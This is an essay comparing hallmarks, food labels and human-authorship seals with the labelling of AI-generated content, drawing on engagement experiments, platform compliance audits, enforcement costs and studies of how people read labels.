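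Consumer and environmental groups pressed the EU for strict rules on GM food. Since 2004 sellers have had to label food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from an approved GM crop. Manufacturers changed their recipes, and labelled GM products became rare in European shops, so shoppers got little of the choice the label was supposed to give them. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed need no label, and Europe still imports huge amounts of GM soya for its livestock.

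In the United States, organic food companies and campaigners wanted compulsory labels on genetically modified food, and large food manufacturers opposed them. The manufacturers' trade association spent about $11 million to defeat a labelling proposal in Washington state in 2013, and a court fined it $18 million for hiding which companies had paid. A Vermont law requiring the labels took effect on 1 July 2016. The cereal maker General Mills put them on its products nationwide because separate packaging for one small state would have cost too much.

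Hershey had already begun replacing beet sugar with cane sugar in its best-known chocolates. Nearly all American sugar beet is genetically modified and sugar cane was not, but the refined sugars are practically identical and nobody could taste the difference. Even so, the agricultural economists Colin Carter and Aleks Schaefer found that beet sugar began selling at a discount to cane sugar around the time of Vermont's law.

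The measured effect on shoppers was milder. Using supermarket sales records, Aaron Adalja, Jūra Liaukonytė and colleagues found little change in demand when Vermont's labels appeared. Publicity about the proposed law had already moved worried shoppers to products with voluntary non-GM seals. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont, compared with the rest of the country, after the labels appeared. Shoppers may have felt more in control once they could see which products to avoid. But the evidence comes from one small state, whose law Congress overrode within a month.

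The federal label that followed, compulsory since 2022, uses the unfamiliar word "bioengineered". Manufacturers could also print a scannable code instead of words, and the rules exempted highly refined ingredients such as sugar until an appeals court rejected that exemption in October 2025. Putting an obscure word behind a code lets manufacturers avoid a conspicuous label without changing their recipes. Meta similarly moved its label for AI-edited pictures into a menu.

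### What an AI label costs the publisher

The clearest recent measurement comes from Copenhagen Business School. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. They showed people Instagram profiles with content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Because the content itself was the same, the labels must have caused the differences. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports how far emotional engagement fell below its level for posts labelled as human-created:

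| Type of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points lower | 46 percentage points lower |
| Informative, such as an explanation of a product | 13 percentage points lower | 27 percentage points lower |

The researchers also tried telling people about the AI only after they had seen an emotional post. That reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced content by about 13 points but did not reduce it for fully AI-generated content. Wessel suggests that users accept AI as a tool as long as a person is behind the post. Publishers in the EU can make little use of this delay, because Article 50 requires disclosure no later than people's first contact with the content.

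The penalty on a real platform looks much smaller. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring disclosure. According to Science Says, a newsletter that summarised a later version, the analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosed posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes. TikTok users may scroll past a label that people in an experiment can hardly miss. Sørensen quotes Wessel's reading of Meta's figures, in which only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels.

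Carney and the other researchers also ran eight experiments that suggest why the penalty exists. They ruled out worries about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations, and found that a label weakens the one-sided bond followers feel with a creator. Participants rated creators who used AI as putting in 15.6% less effort. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed difficult to use, so a creator may recover some goodwill by describing the work involved.

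AI labels do not always reduce engagement. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found little or no effect. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 participants, found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not change engagement.

A far larger field experiment, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, tested advertising with computer-generated presenters on more than 1.8 million consumers. Disclosing that the presenter was AI reduced clicks and short video views, particularly when the presenter looked very realistic. But with disclosure, people who had dealt with such presenters before engaged more with the realistic ones than with the less human-looking ones. If familiarity has the same effect elsewhere, the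 penalty may shrink as AI content becomes ordinary.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust and perceived quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who trusted people less after learning they had used AI, even if the participants already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated" instead of "human-created".

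The effect of an AI label also depends on its setting. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The internet today also mixes human and AI content.

On price, the best evidence goes the other way. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a market for small computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed some of the games with an AI assistant, and an AI designed others on its own. Buyers tried a game and then stated how much of their own money they would pay to play it for at least a minute more. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones.

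The researchers disclosed each game's designer to only some of the buyers. Across the studies, uninformed buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games and informed buyers offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The informed buyers had noticed the labels, since they later correctly recalled the designer of 92.8% of the games. The uninformed buyers could not tell which games the AI had designed.

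The result covers one kind of product, priced below a dollar. Still, it fits the history of the German knife, because these buyers had tested the game and had no particular interest in its designer. Someone who follows a travel influencer partly wants the company of a real person, and an AI label takes that away however good the picture is. Penalties measured on emotional posts therefore shouldn't be generalized to all AI content.

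Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. According to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), about a fifth of the games released in 2025 did so, and games with a disclosure have earned an estimated $660 million. Their share of positive reviews was 11.9 points below that of a comparison group. But every game in that group had more than 80% positive reviews, so the gap is weak evidence of the label's effect. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more complaints about AI in negative reviews of games that disclosed it.

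*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports developers' complaints that the label alone draws bad reviews, however little AI they used. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, argues that disclosure makes no sense because nearly all future games will involve AI. He has a point about the label's wording, since a mark on almost every product gives buyers almost no information. Steam has since narrowed its disclosure rule to AI-made content that ships with the game, which excludes development tools. Like the EU's exemption for minor edits, the change keeps the mark informative and avoids penalizing developers for routine AI help.

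Unlabelled AI work can receive the credit that people give to human makers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or a machine. People believed that their own favourite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others believed this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. The pattern also held for AI-made favourites. In every opinion group, including those most hostile to AI art, between 34% and 41% of people chose as their favourite an AI picture that they believed was human-made. Those pictures would have lost some admirers if they had been labelled, so their publishers gained by not labelling them.

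### Marking the genuine instead

If publishers avoid the unwelcome label, genuine work could be marked instead, since its makers have a reason to want the mark. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at recognising AI content as it improves. In Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he argues that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and suggests that camera makers sign pictures when people take them. Leica, Sony and Nikon have worked on such cameras, according to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*. California's law will require device makers to offer signing from 2028.

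The proposal to mark genuine work gets the incentive right, because a forger gains nothing by removing the mark. Laws against removing marks therefore matter less. The proposal would also suit Meta, which would have less AI content to find. But it brings back the old temptation to forge the mark, as Adam Horshack did when he got a Nikon camera to sign an image of a pug flying an airliner. And as *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out, even a valid signature does not establish that a person made the work without AI.

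Writing has no equivalent of a camera that signs its photographs, so its seals rely on the author's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, announced its "Human Authored" mark in early 2025, initially for its members and for books with a single author (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The Guild has since opened the mark to other American authors for $10 a title. Britain's Society of Authors runs a similar scheme with a signed declaration and a searchable database, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*.

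Canada's version opened in November 2026. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that authors make a legal declaration about their own process, and that the union will not advise on whether a particular work qualifies. The mark covers only the text of a book. Authors may use AI for spelling, research, brainstorming and outlining, so a novel can carry the mark even if a chatbot outlined its plot. Co-authored books and writers outside the union are not eligible.

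In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), an organiser of the Canadian scheme defends it as a promise to readers that was never intended as proof. Nearly a hundred authors had registered by the morning after the launch. A signed promise makes a liar answerable, like the sponsor's mark on silver, but it does less to deter someone who expects never to be caught. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes another seal, which costs $50 a year and also relies on authors' pledges. It also recalls a cover artist who falsely swore that a picture involved no AI.

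Competing seals add to the problem. PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026) reports that the BBC found at least eight schemes, with labels such as "Proudly Human", that define AI differently. In music, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) argues that such claims will remain marketing until the industry has a neutral standard that distributors enforce. Growers and wine merchants argued over definitions for centuries, but an authority eventually settled what each name meant.

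The cost of proof is also a problem for small creators. A $10 fee is trivial for a publisher but noticeable for a poet who sells thirty copies, and a photographer with an old camera may have to buy a new one to get signed pictures. Like the seller with the £3 jar, they have genuine work, but proving it costs too much, so they remain in the unmarked group with the fakes. Alliance Lab's *Labelling Human Work in the Face of the AI Flow* (2026) notes a related worry in poorer countries, where creators may have to meet standards written elsewhere without the equipment to verify their work.

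Honest work without a human-authorship seal could lose value as the seals spread. If most human authors had one, readers would reasonably start to suspect the rest. AI labels seem to have the opposite effect, since *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found that they made unlabelled pictures look slightly more authentic. Neither effect is welcome to honest creators without a seal or to readers who have to guess what is authentic.

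Suspicion of AI writing already affects books that carry no label. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. Of the reviews of books about generative AI, 35.1% accused the book of being AI-written, compared with 5.7% for gardening books. The reviews don't establish who wrote the books. Publishers and agents now consult detectors such as Pangram, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that some authors are changing their writing in response. In Lynch's *The detection wars* (2026), Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, discusses due process and does not consider certifying writing as human-made the priority.

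Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas, lost a book deal in July 2026 without any finding that he had used AI. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports a $2.4 million two-book offer for his crime novel after an auction with fourteen bidders. After readers of the manuscript began saying it looked like AI, his agents withdrew it because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about how he wrote it. Falade denied using AI and offered dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages as evidence. Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026) advises other writers to start keeping such records before anyone asks, which costs little money but gives honest writers more work.

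## How often are the rules obeyed, and what does enforcement cost?

A missing mark is informative only if most sellers obey the rule that requires it. If nearly every AI-made picture carried a label, viewers could reasonably take an unlabelled one for a photograph, and photographers would not need a seal of their own. Britain has enforced hallmarking of precious metal for centuries, and India has recently built a far larger scheme. Journalists have begun to measure how often AI content is labelled.

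### Fewer hallmarks and fewer inspectors

The four British assay offices marked 34.8 million articles in 2001 and about 8 million in 2024, a fall of 77%. The British Hallmarking Council, which supervises them, blames years of public spending cuts, Brexit, changing tastes, the rising price of gold and more fraudulent sales online. It also cites the pandemic and the full customs checks that EU countries have applied to British exports since 2021, but does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

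The number of hallmarks is a poor measure of obedience because only one of these causes, the online fraud, involves breaking the law. A shopper who buys a steel watch instead of a gold one breaks no rule. High gold prices also encourage makers to produce lighter pieces, and a gold article under one gram needs no hallmark.

The fall still weakens enforcement, because fees pay for the system. The London Assay Office charges £18 for a packet of one or two articles, and £22 plus £1.45 an article for a larger packet (*New pricing effective 6 April 2026*). A manufacturer who sends 100 rings pays £167, or £1.67 a ring. A craftsman who sends one ring pays £18, nearly eleven times as much per ring.

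Supervision costs very little by comparison. Parallel Parliament's *British Hallmarking Council* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer that the council cost £112,650 to run in 2024 and had one part-time employee. That is about 1.4 pence for each article marked. The council lists its dependence on the secretary's personal equipment for computing as a risk. It also calls the fall in hallmarking a critical concern for its finances, since the assay offices provide all its money.

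The council has no shop inspectors, so that work falls to trading standards officers, whom local authorities employ to enforce consumer law. Their budgets have fallen by more than half in a decade and their numbers by 30% to 50%. The remaining officers also deal with unsafe building materials and e-bike batteries, which can kill people, so it is reasonable that they seldom put hallmarks first.

Officers can still act when somebody brings them a clear case. In 2024 an organisation calling itself the Cambria Assay Office opened without the council's approval. The existing assay offices noticed, and the council referred the matter to trading standards. The new office stopped all hallmarking and received only an informal warning. That year the council also gave an award to officers in Hull who had uncovered a suspected hallmarking fraud worth more than £400,000 and sent the case to prosecutors.

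### What inspectors found in London

Because so few public officers were available, the London Assay Office paid for a campaign of shop visits itself. Its *London Trading Standards win 2025 Touchstone Award for “Stamping Out” hallmarking infractions* describes the campaign, which began in 2023. A contractor, WRi Group, ran it with trading standards teams from eight London boroughs. They visited 311 retailers, from market stalls to famous brands' boutiques, and found more than 75% in breach of the Hallmarking Act.

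Most of those breaches were failures to display the official notice explaining hallmarks. Every dealer in precious metal must display it, but many did not know about the requirement. A shop without the notice might still sell only properly marked metal, so the figure does not mean that three quarters of shops sold unmarked metal. The teams also gathered 132 intelligence reports during the campaign. If tip-offs guided some of the visits, the shops visited were probably less compliant than average.

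By the time the campaign won its award, the officers had given more than 200 warnings, seized unmarked jewellery worth over £250,000 and had four criminal prosecutions under way. Most of the value came from one day in March 2025, when officers in Camden took more than 800 items with an estimated retail value of £200,000. Sellers who break the law by accident need different treatment from the few who do so on a large scale. A leaflet will probably be enough to fix a missing notice, but it won't stop a trader who knows his stock is unmarked.

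Britain has about 6,870 jewellery businesses, including makers and wholesalers. At 311 visits in roughly two years, inspectors would need more than 40 years to visit them all.

An assay office that pays for enforcement can also earn money from it, since it collects a fee whenever a frightened retailer sends in unmarked stock. Its interest still matches the buyer's, because the London Assay Office gains nothing by overlooking a shop that avoids its fees. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, were paid by the plants they checked, and so had a reason to overlook pollution. The assay office's interest would be a problem only if it pressed for marks that buyers do not need.

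### The ring that is only a listing

Officers cannot physically inspect an online shop's stock. For ten days in spring 2019, the firms WRi Group and INCOPRO searched sites such as Amazon, eBay and Preloved for gold jewellery. The Goldsmiths' Company's *BHC warns a third of all “gold” jewellery sold online* reports that 6,377 of the 17,657 listings they found, or 36%, did not advertise a hallmark. The investigators suspected that 4,278, or 24% of the total, were fake. More than half of the suspect items were on eBay.

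The headline's "third" comes from the first figure, which is the weaker evidence because a private seller may own a genuine hallmarked ring and not think to mention the mark. Nobody tested the metal of the suspect pieces, and the organisations that commissioned the search wanted a stricter law. Even if the true proportion of fakes was half what they suspected, one listing in eight was still for fake gold.

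Prosecuting these sellers is difficult. In an open letter to the business secretary in December 2025, the four UK Assay Offices said that enforcement depends on proving that someone possessed an unmarked article for sale. Parliament wrote that test in 1973 with shops in mind. An online marketplace can say it is only an intermediary, and the seller who has the article may be in another country.

The assay offices asked the government to consult on four changes:

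- The law would define online marketplaces and selling through social media.
- Marketplaces would count as traders and share responsibility for ensuring that precious metal on their sites has a hallmark.
- A listing, a livestream or an influencer's promotion would count as an offer to sell.
- Assay offices and trading standards officers could monitor sites, ask for the removal of listings and request data from the platforms.

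Their main argument is that marketplaces are best placed to prevent breaches on a large scale, because they control the listings, the payments and the software that determines what shoppers see. This is convincing for missing marks, since a marketplace could refuse any listing described as gold unless the seller supplied a photograph of the hallmark. It is less convincing for false marks, because a marketplace that never handles the item cannot test it. Fulfilment houses, which store and post goods for sellers, do handle the items, and the British Hallmarking Council wants these firms to share responsibility too.

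In February 2026 the minister Kate Dearden replied that the law had not kept pace with online selling (Singla, 2026, *Government Signals Intent to Amend Hallmarking Legislation*). She said the government intended to amend it when parliamentary time allowed, which sets no date, and invited the assay offices to discuss the details with officials.

The Goldsmiths' Company's *Government announces plans to abolish the British Hallmarking Council* reports that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the abolition as an example of removing regulators that overlap with others. Abolition would save taxpayers almost nothing directly, because the assay offices already pay for the council. The business department, which would take over the council's work, asked for a survey of the trade that closed on 22 December 2025, according to Birmingham Assay Office's *Have Your Say*. The council keeps all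 its statutory duties until Parliament passes a new law, Sheffield Assay Office reports.

### India's numbered gold

India began making gold hallmarking compulsory in June 2021, starting with districts that had a testing centre. The government has added districts in stages, reaching 343 in September 2023 and 373 in July 2025 (Lokmat Times, *Seven more districts added in 6th phase of mandatory hallmarking*). The total was 392 in August 2026 (Business Standard, *Mandatory hallmarking of gold jewellery expanded to 392 districts*, 2026) and 398 by November (Punjabi Jagran, *Gold Hallmarking New Rules*, 2026). That is about half the districts in the country.

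Each piece hallmarked in India carries its own six-character code. A buyer can enter the code in an app from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), which runs the scheme, and compare the record with the piece. British hallmarks do not identify individual pieces, so a buyer has no such record to check a good copy against. The Indian check can expose a forger who copies a ring's code onto a bracelet, but not one who copies it onto a similar ring. A watermark that leads to someone else's Content Credentials has the same weakness.

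According to IMPRI, an Indian policy research institute, India's scheme had hallmarked more than 400 million gold items by November 2024 and around 600 million by March 2026. The increase works out to about 12 million items a month, more than Britain hallmarks in a year. IMPRI cautions that the growth reflects wider coverage and a growing gold market at least as much as better compliance, and that the BIS publishes no compliance rate.

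A draft report by India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, suggests that the BIS has not checked enough to know how often the rules are obeyed. The auditor found that more than 43% of the compulsory checks on testing centres never took place, according to Business Today's *2,194 gold hallmarking audits missed in five years* (2026). Together, the two figures imply that about 5,100 checks were due. The BIS must also inspect every registered jeweller's shop at least once a year, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026), but the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reports that more than four in five had gone years without an inspection.

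Missed inspections don't prove that the gold is bad, but they leave testing centres free to compete in ways that should worry buyers. *Jewellers’ Body GJC Urges Centre To Roll Back 67% Gold Hallmarking Fee* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the main jewellers' association has heard of aggressive discounts and commercial inducements among firms competing for hallmarking work. A centre that cuts its price to win a jeweller's business has the same incentive as a Gujarati auditor to be lenient.

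The association made the complaint while opposing a rise in the fee that jewellers pay, from ₹45 to ₹75 an article, in September 2026. The fee is the same whatever an article weighs, so it falls hardest on small pieces. With gold at roughly ₹13,500 a gram in November, the new fee came to about 0.6% of the value of the metal in a one-gram ring and 0.01% for a heavy necklace. Even at the old rate, 600 million marks would have cost jewellers ₹27 billion. Skipping a few thousand inspections seems to have saved little by comparison.

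Hallmarking silver in India, by comparison, is voluntary. The Bureau of Indian Standards introduced individual codes for silver in September 2025, and in the following year centres marked more than 7.7 million silver pieces, up from 3.2 million in the financial year 2024–25, according to The Pioneer's *Over 77 lakh silver jewellery hallmarked with HUID number in 1 year* (2026). The codes may not have caused the whole increase, but thousands of jewellers chose to pay for a mark that the law did not require.

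French winegrowers also helped pay for their own inspection. Under the 1935 appellation law they paid a levy of two francs a hectolitre, or 100 francs a year for a hectare producing 50 hectolitres, the usual upper limit. The higher prices that Merel and colleagues found help to explain why growers accepted the cost.

Jewellers and winegrowers pay for checks because buyers will pay more for a marked product. A publisher who expects an AI label to drive followers away has no such reason to pay for verification, so the money for enforcement must come from taxes, fines or mandatory charges on firms.

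### How often platforms label AI content

The most useful measurements of AI labelling so far come from the publication Indicator. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

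Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, analysed which generators' files each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised all of Google's and OpenAI's files; missed Meta's |
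| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's; missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's; missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's |

The two scores of 67% are what we would expect if a platform recognised two of the three companies' files and missed the third. IPTC attributes the pattern to generators using two different places to record that AI made a picture. Google and OpenAI use Content Credentials, while Meta uses an ordinary metadata field that IPTC defined. LinkedIn seems to read only Content Credentials, and Instagram only the metadata field. Pinterest reads both, but its software could not handle the more complex version of Content Credentials that Google used.

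IPTC recommends that every generator write the statement in both places. Meta has less excuse than most, because it sits on C2PA's steering committee and owns both the generator and Instagram.

A few software changes could correct most of these failures, whereas no single change would make several hundred London jewellers comply. LinkedIn, for example, would have labelled nearly everything in the March test if it had also read Meta's field.

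The audits probably also overstate how often platforms label AI content because of the files they tested. All of them came from large companies that mark their output, and Indicator did not try to hide the files' origin. Someone who wants to deceive people can strip the metadata or use a model that adds none. The audits measure how often platforms label files that carry information about their origin, so the rate for all AI content must be lower.

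The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test with a worse result. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so viewers could not have used them to check the file either. One clip cannot give a reliable rate, but a fluke of one upload probably does not explain why every platform removed the credentials.

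AI tools sometimes omit the marks. The Washington Post notes that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. In March 2025, a study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of 50 widely used AI image generators found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% put a visible label on deepfakes. Many of the 50 were small services built on models from a few larger firms. Those firms could improve many services at once by building marking into their models.

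None of this was necessarily illegal. The EU and Californian duties on providers had not begun when Indicator ran either audit, and the platforms had only made promises. Instagram could repeat its score today without breaching Article 50, which does not require platforms to label content. The same score would break the law in China, and from 1 January 2027 Californian law will prohibit platforms from ignoring provenance data in widely used formats.

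### Enforcement of the AI laws so far

China has the longest enforcement record. Before its labelling measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration ran a campaign against the misuse of AI that covered missing labels, and in June 2025 it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. In February 2026 it reported penalising more than 13,000 accounts and removing more than 540,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content.

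These large numbers have the same defect as India's 600 million hallmarks. Nobody can calculate what share of unlabelled items the regulator caught without knowing how many remained. Removals would rise if enforcement improved, but also if more people broke the rules. Running an audit like Indicator's on Chinese platforms every few months would measure progress better and cost very little.

The EU has had little time to enforce Article 50, which has applied only since August. Member states had until August 2025 to name the national authorities that do most of the enforcement, and many missed the deadline. Those that have yet to name an authority are unlikely to have trained its staff.

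The nearest European precedent concerns another mark of origin, Twitter's blue tick. The company once gave it to accounts whose owners it had verified, but after Twitter became X, anyone could buy one. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it judged that the tick deceived users. This was the first such fine under the Digital Services Act. A fake picture does most of its damage within days, so a two-year case can only change how a platform behaves in general.

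California's law lets the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers sue, so a city can act without waiting for the state. At $5,000 a day, a company that was required to offer a public detector from 2 August and still had none would have run up $630,000 in penalties by 5 December. That is modest for a large AI company, which could accept it as the price of delay, and a city's lawyers might spend a good part of it on the case. Bad publicity may therefore worry the company more than the penalty.

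### Uploaders or platforms?

British hallmarking inspectors face the same choice between pursuing each seller of an unmarked ring and pursuing the marketplace that lists the rings. A hypothetical platform illustrates how the costs differ.

Suppose people post 10 million pictures a day on a platform, AI made one million of them, and half of those contain a readable mark. If the duty falls on uploaders, they must declare the other 500,000 themselves. A regulator with 100 investigators, each closing eight cases a day, could deal with 800 of these, or one in 625. If leaving off the label is worth £2 to an uploader, a fine would have to exceed £1,250 to deter someone who knew the odds. Many offenders would be anonymous or abroad, and a fine of that size would be harsh for a teenager who forgot to tick a box.

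Checking the platform is far cheaper. A regulator could post 200 marked files and count the labels, as Indicator did with a journalist and a few weeks' work. If the platform labels 90% of such files, the test will give a result between about 86% and 94% 19 times out of 20. That is precise enough to catch a platform that performs as badly as Instagram did. The regulator also deals with only one company, which has a known address and can pay a fine.

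The saving applies only to files that arrive with a mark. To find the other 500,000 AI pictures, the platform would need a detector that analyses the pictures themselves. Suppose it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the nine million genuine pictures. The platform would then apply 400,000 correct labels and 180,000 false ones every day. If people appealed one in ten of the false labels, and each appeal took five minutes to review, the platform would need about 190 full-time reviewers. Photographers who did not appeal would be left with false labels on their pictures.

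California's rule for platforms avoids most of this expense because it covers only provenance data already in the file. China's rule does not, and it leads to some genuine pictures being labelled as AI-generated, though only as "suspected". India's system of asking uploaders whether their content is AI-generated and checking their answers costs more than reading marks, but gives honest uploaders an easy way to comply.

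The cheapest useful duty is therefore for platforms to keep any marks on uploaded content and show them to users. Regulators could enforce it with small, repeated, unannounced tests. It would not stop people from removing the marks before uploading, so a duty on uploaders is also worth keeping, provided that the authorities enforce it only in serious cases, as London's officers did when they warned most shops and prosecuted a few.

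Enforcing platform duties has a cost that the invented example leaves out, because large companies can afford to contest every decision. The EU partly offsets this cost by charging the largest platforms and search engines for their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. The fee can reach 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual profit. Fees for 2023 totalled about €45 million, which covered all the duties in the act, not just those on deceptive content. Like the plants in Gujarat, these companies pay for their own checks, but they cannot switch to a more lenient inspector as the plants could.

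## Do people notice the marks and understand them?

Britain has hallmarked silver for centuries, yet in a July 2026 YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults, only 52% were confident that they understood what a hallmark means. Among those aged 18 to 24, the figure was 24%. After YouGov explained the mark, 92% called hallmarking important and 87% said they would be likely to look for a mark or ask about one before buying, according to Edinburgh Assay Office's *New YouGov Survey Shows Consumers Value Hallmarking Once They Understand its Purpose*.

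The UK's assay offices, which charge for every hallmark, commissioned the poll while they were asking the government to change the law. It measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Respondents had also just read that hallmarks protect them, so few were likely to call the marks unimportant. The 52% figure measures confidence, so it includes people who are sure but wrong, such as anyone who thinks the anchor on a spoon means it was made in Birmingham rather than tested there. The poll is better evidence that people welcome an explanation of the marks. British shops must already display an official notice that explains them, but London's inspectors often found it missing.

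Fewer shoppers recognise the EU's logos for protected food names than its logo for organic food. In a 2020 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 56% of people recognised the organic logo, a green leaf, but no more than about a fifth recognised either of the main logos for protected place names. These two logos have the same design in different colours. One means that every stage of production took place in the named area, and the other means that at least one stage did. Bresaola della Valtellina, a dried beef from the Italian Alps, has the second logo, although its makers often use beef from Brazil. A shopper could hardly work that out from the logo's colour. Champagne is easier for shoppers to identify because they can rely on the word on the bottle.

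People can also know a mark well and misread it. For years web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid security certificate. It meant that nobody could read or alter the data travelling between the user and the site, but it showed nothing about whether the site's owner was honest. In 2021 research by Google, only 11% of participants correctly understood the padlock. Many took it to mean that the site was trustworthy, although by then nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had one. Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon in September 2023.

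Some companies had paid extra for a certificate that put their legal name beside the padlock in the browser's address bar. When Google's researchers removed the name for some Chrome users, those users went on entering passwords and card details as before. They had evidently not been looking for the name, so its absence did not warn them. Google moved it out of the address bar in 2019.

### Seeing the label

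In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the picture. Some participants still wrote afterwards that they had missed the banner at first. It would be easier to miss in a busy social media feed, where people often give a post only a few seconds.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, held five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU, starting in December 2024. Meta had been labelling AI content since May 2024, and the participants were unusually comfortable with technology. Even so, AI labels had played little part in most participants' time online, and some had never heard of them.

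The platforms' designs are partly to blame. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the research group AI Forensics, found that Instagram showed no AI labels to people who used it in a web browser, and that elsewhere users often had to expand a post's description to find the label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that on some posts Instagram still put its only notice, "Likely made with AI", in the description. The Code of Practice's rule against hiding notices behind a click does not apply to platforms that only carry other people's posts.

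AI labels work less well for blind users than for sighted ones. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) reports interviews with sighted, blind and low-vision people. Sighted participants liked a short, single-line label, which they found clear and unintrusive. None of the blind or low-vision participants interacted with such a label because, according to the study, page layouts kept screen readers, which speak a page aloud, from conveying what the label meant. Sighted users could also miss the label in Instagram's app, which rotated it with other text in the same spot.

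### "AI-made" and "false"

A newspaper may illustrate an accurate report with an AI-generated image, but many readers treat an AI label as a sign that the claim is false. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label called them AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. The label lowered accuracy ratings about a third as much as one that called the headline false.

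Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on pictures in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. In the first, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. In a comparison of a random person who saw the label with one who did not, the person who saw it would believe the claim less about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Every picture in these experiments was AI-made and misleading, so lower belief was always correct, and the results could not show whether the labels made people more discerning or only more suspicious.

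Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed a survey in April 2025 that could separate the two. Each of its 1,354 participants, about half from the US and half from the EU, judged 24 posts. Half the posts had real photographs and half had AI pictures, and half of each kind made true claims and half made false ones. One group saw no labels, a second saw a correct label on every AI picture, and a third saw some correct and some wrong labels. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

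| Picture | Claim | Correct judgements when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | More |
| AI-made | True | Fewer |
| Photograph | False | Fewer |
| Photograph | True | No clear change |

Labels helped people slightly with false posts, which participants rejected 84.9% of the time when the AI picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. Across all posts, however, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They made about one extra mistake per 100 posts, a difference that was barely statistically significant. People who read a label as "false" and a missing label as "true" would produce roughly this pattern.

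The result depends on the mix of true and false posts. Fact-checking sites had too few true claims with AI pictures, so the researchers rewrote captions to get equal numbers of true and false ones. On a platform where most realistic AI pictures accompany false claims, a reader who treats the label as a warning will be right more often than wrong. That habit becomes more harmful as honest publishers use more AI pictures.

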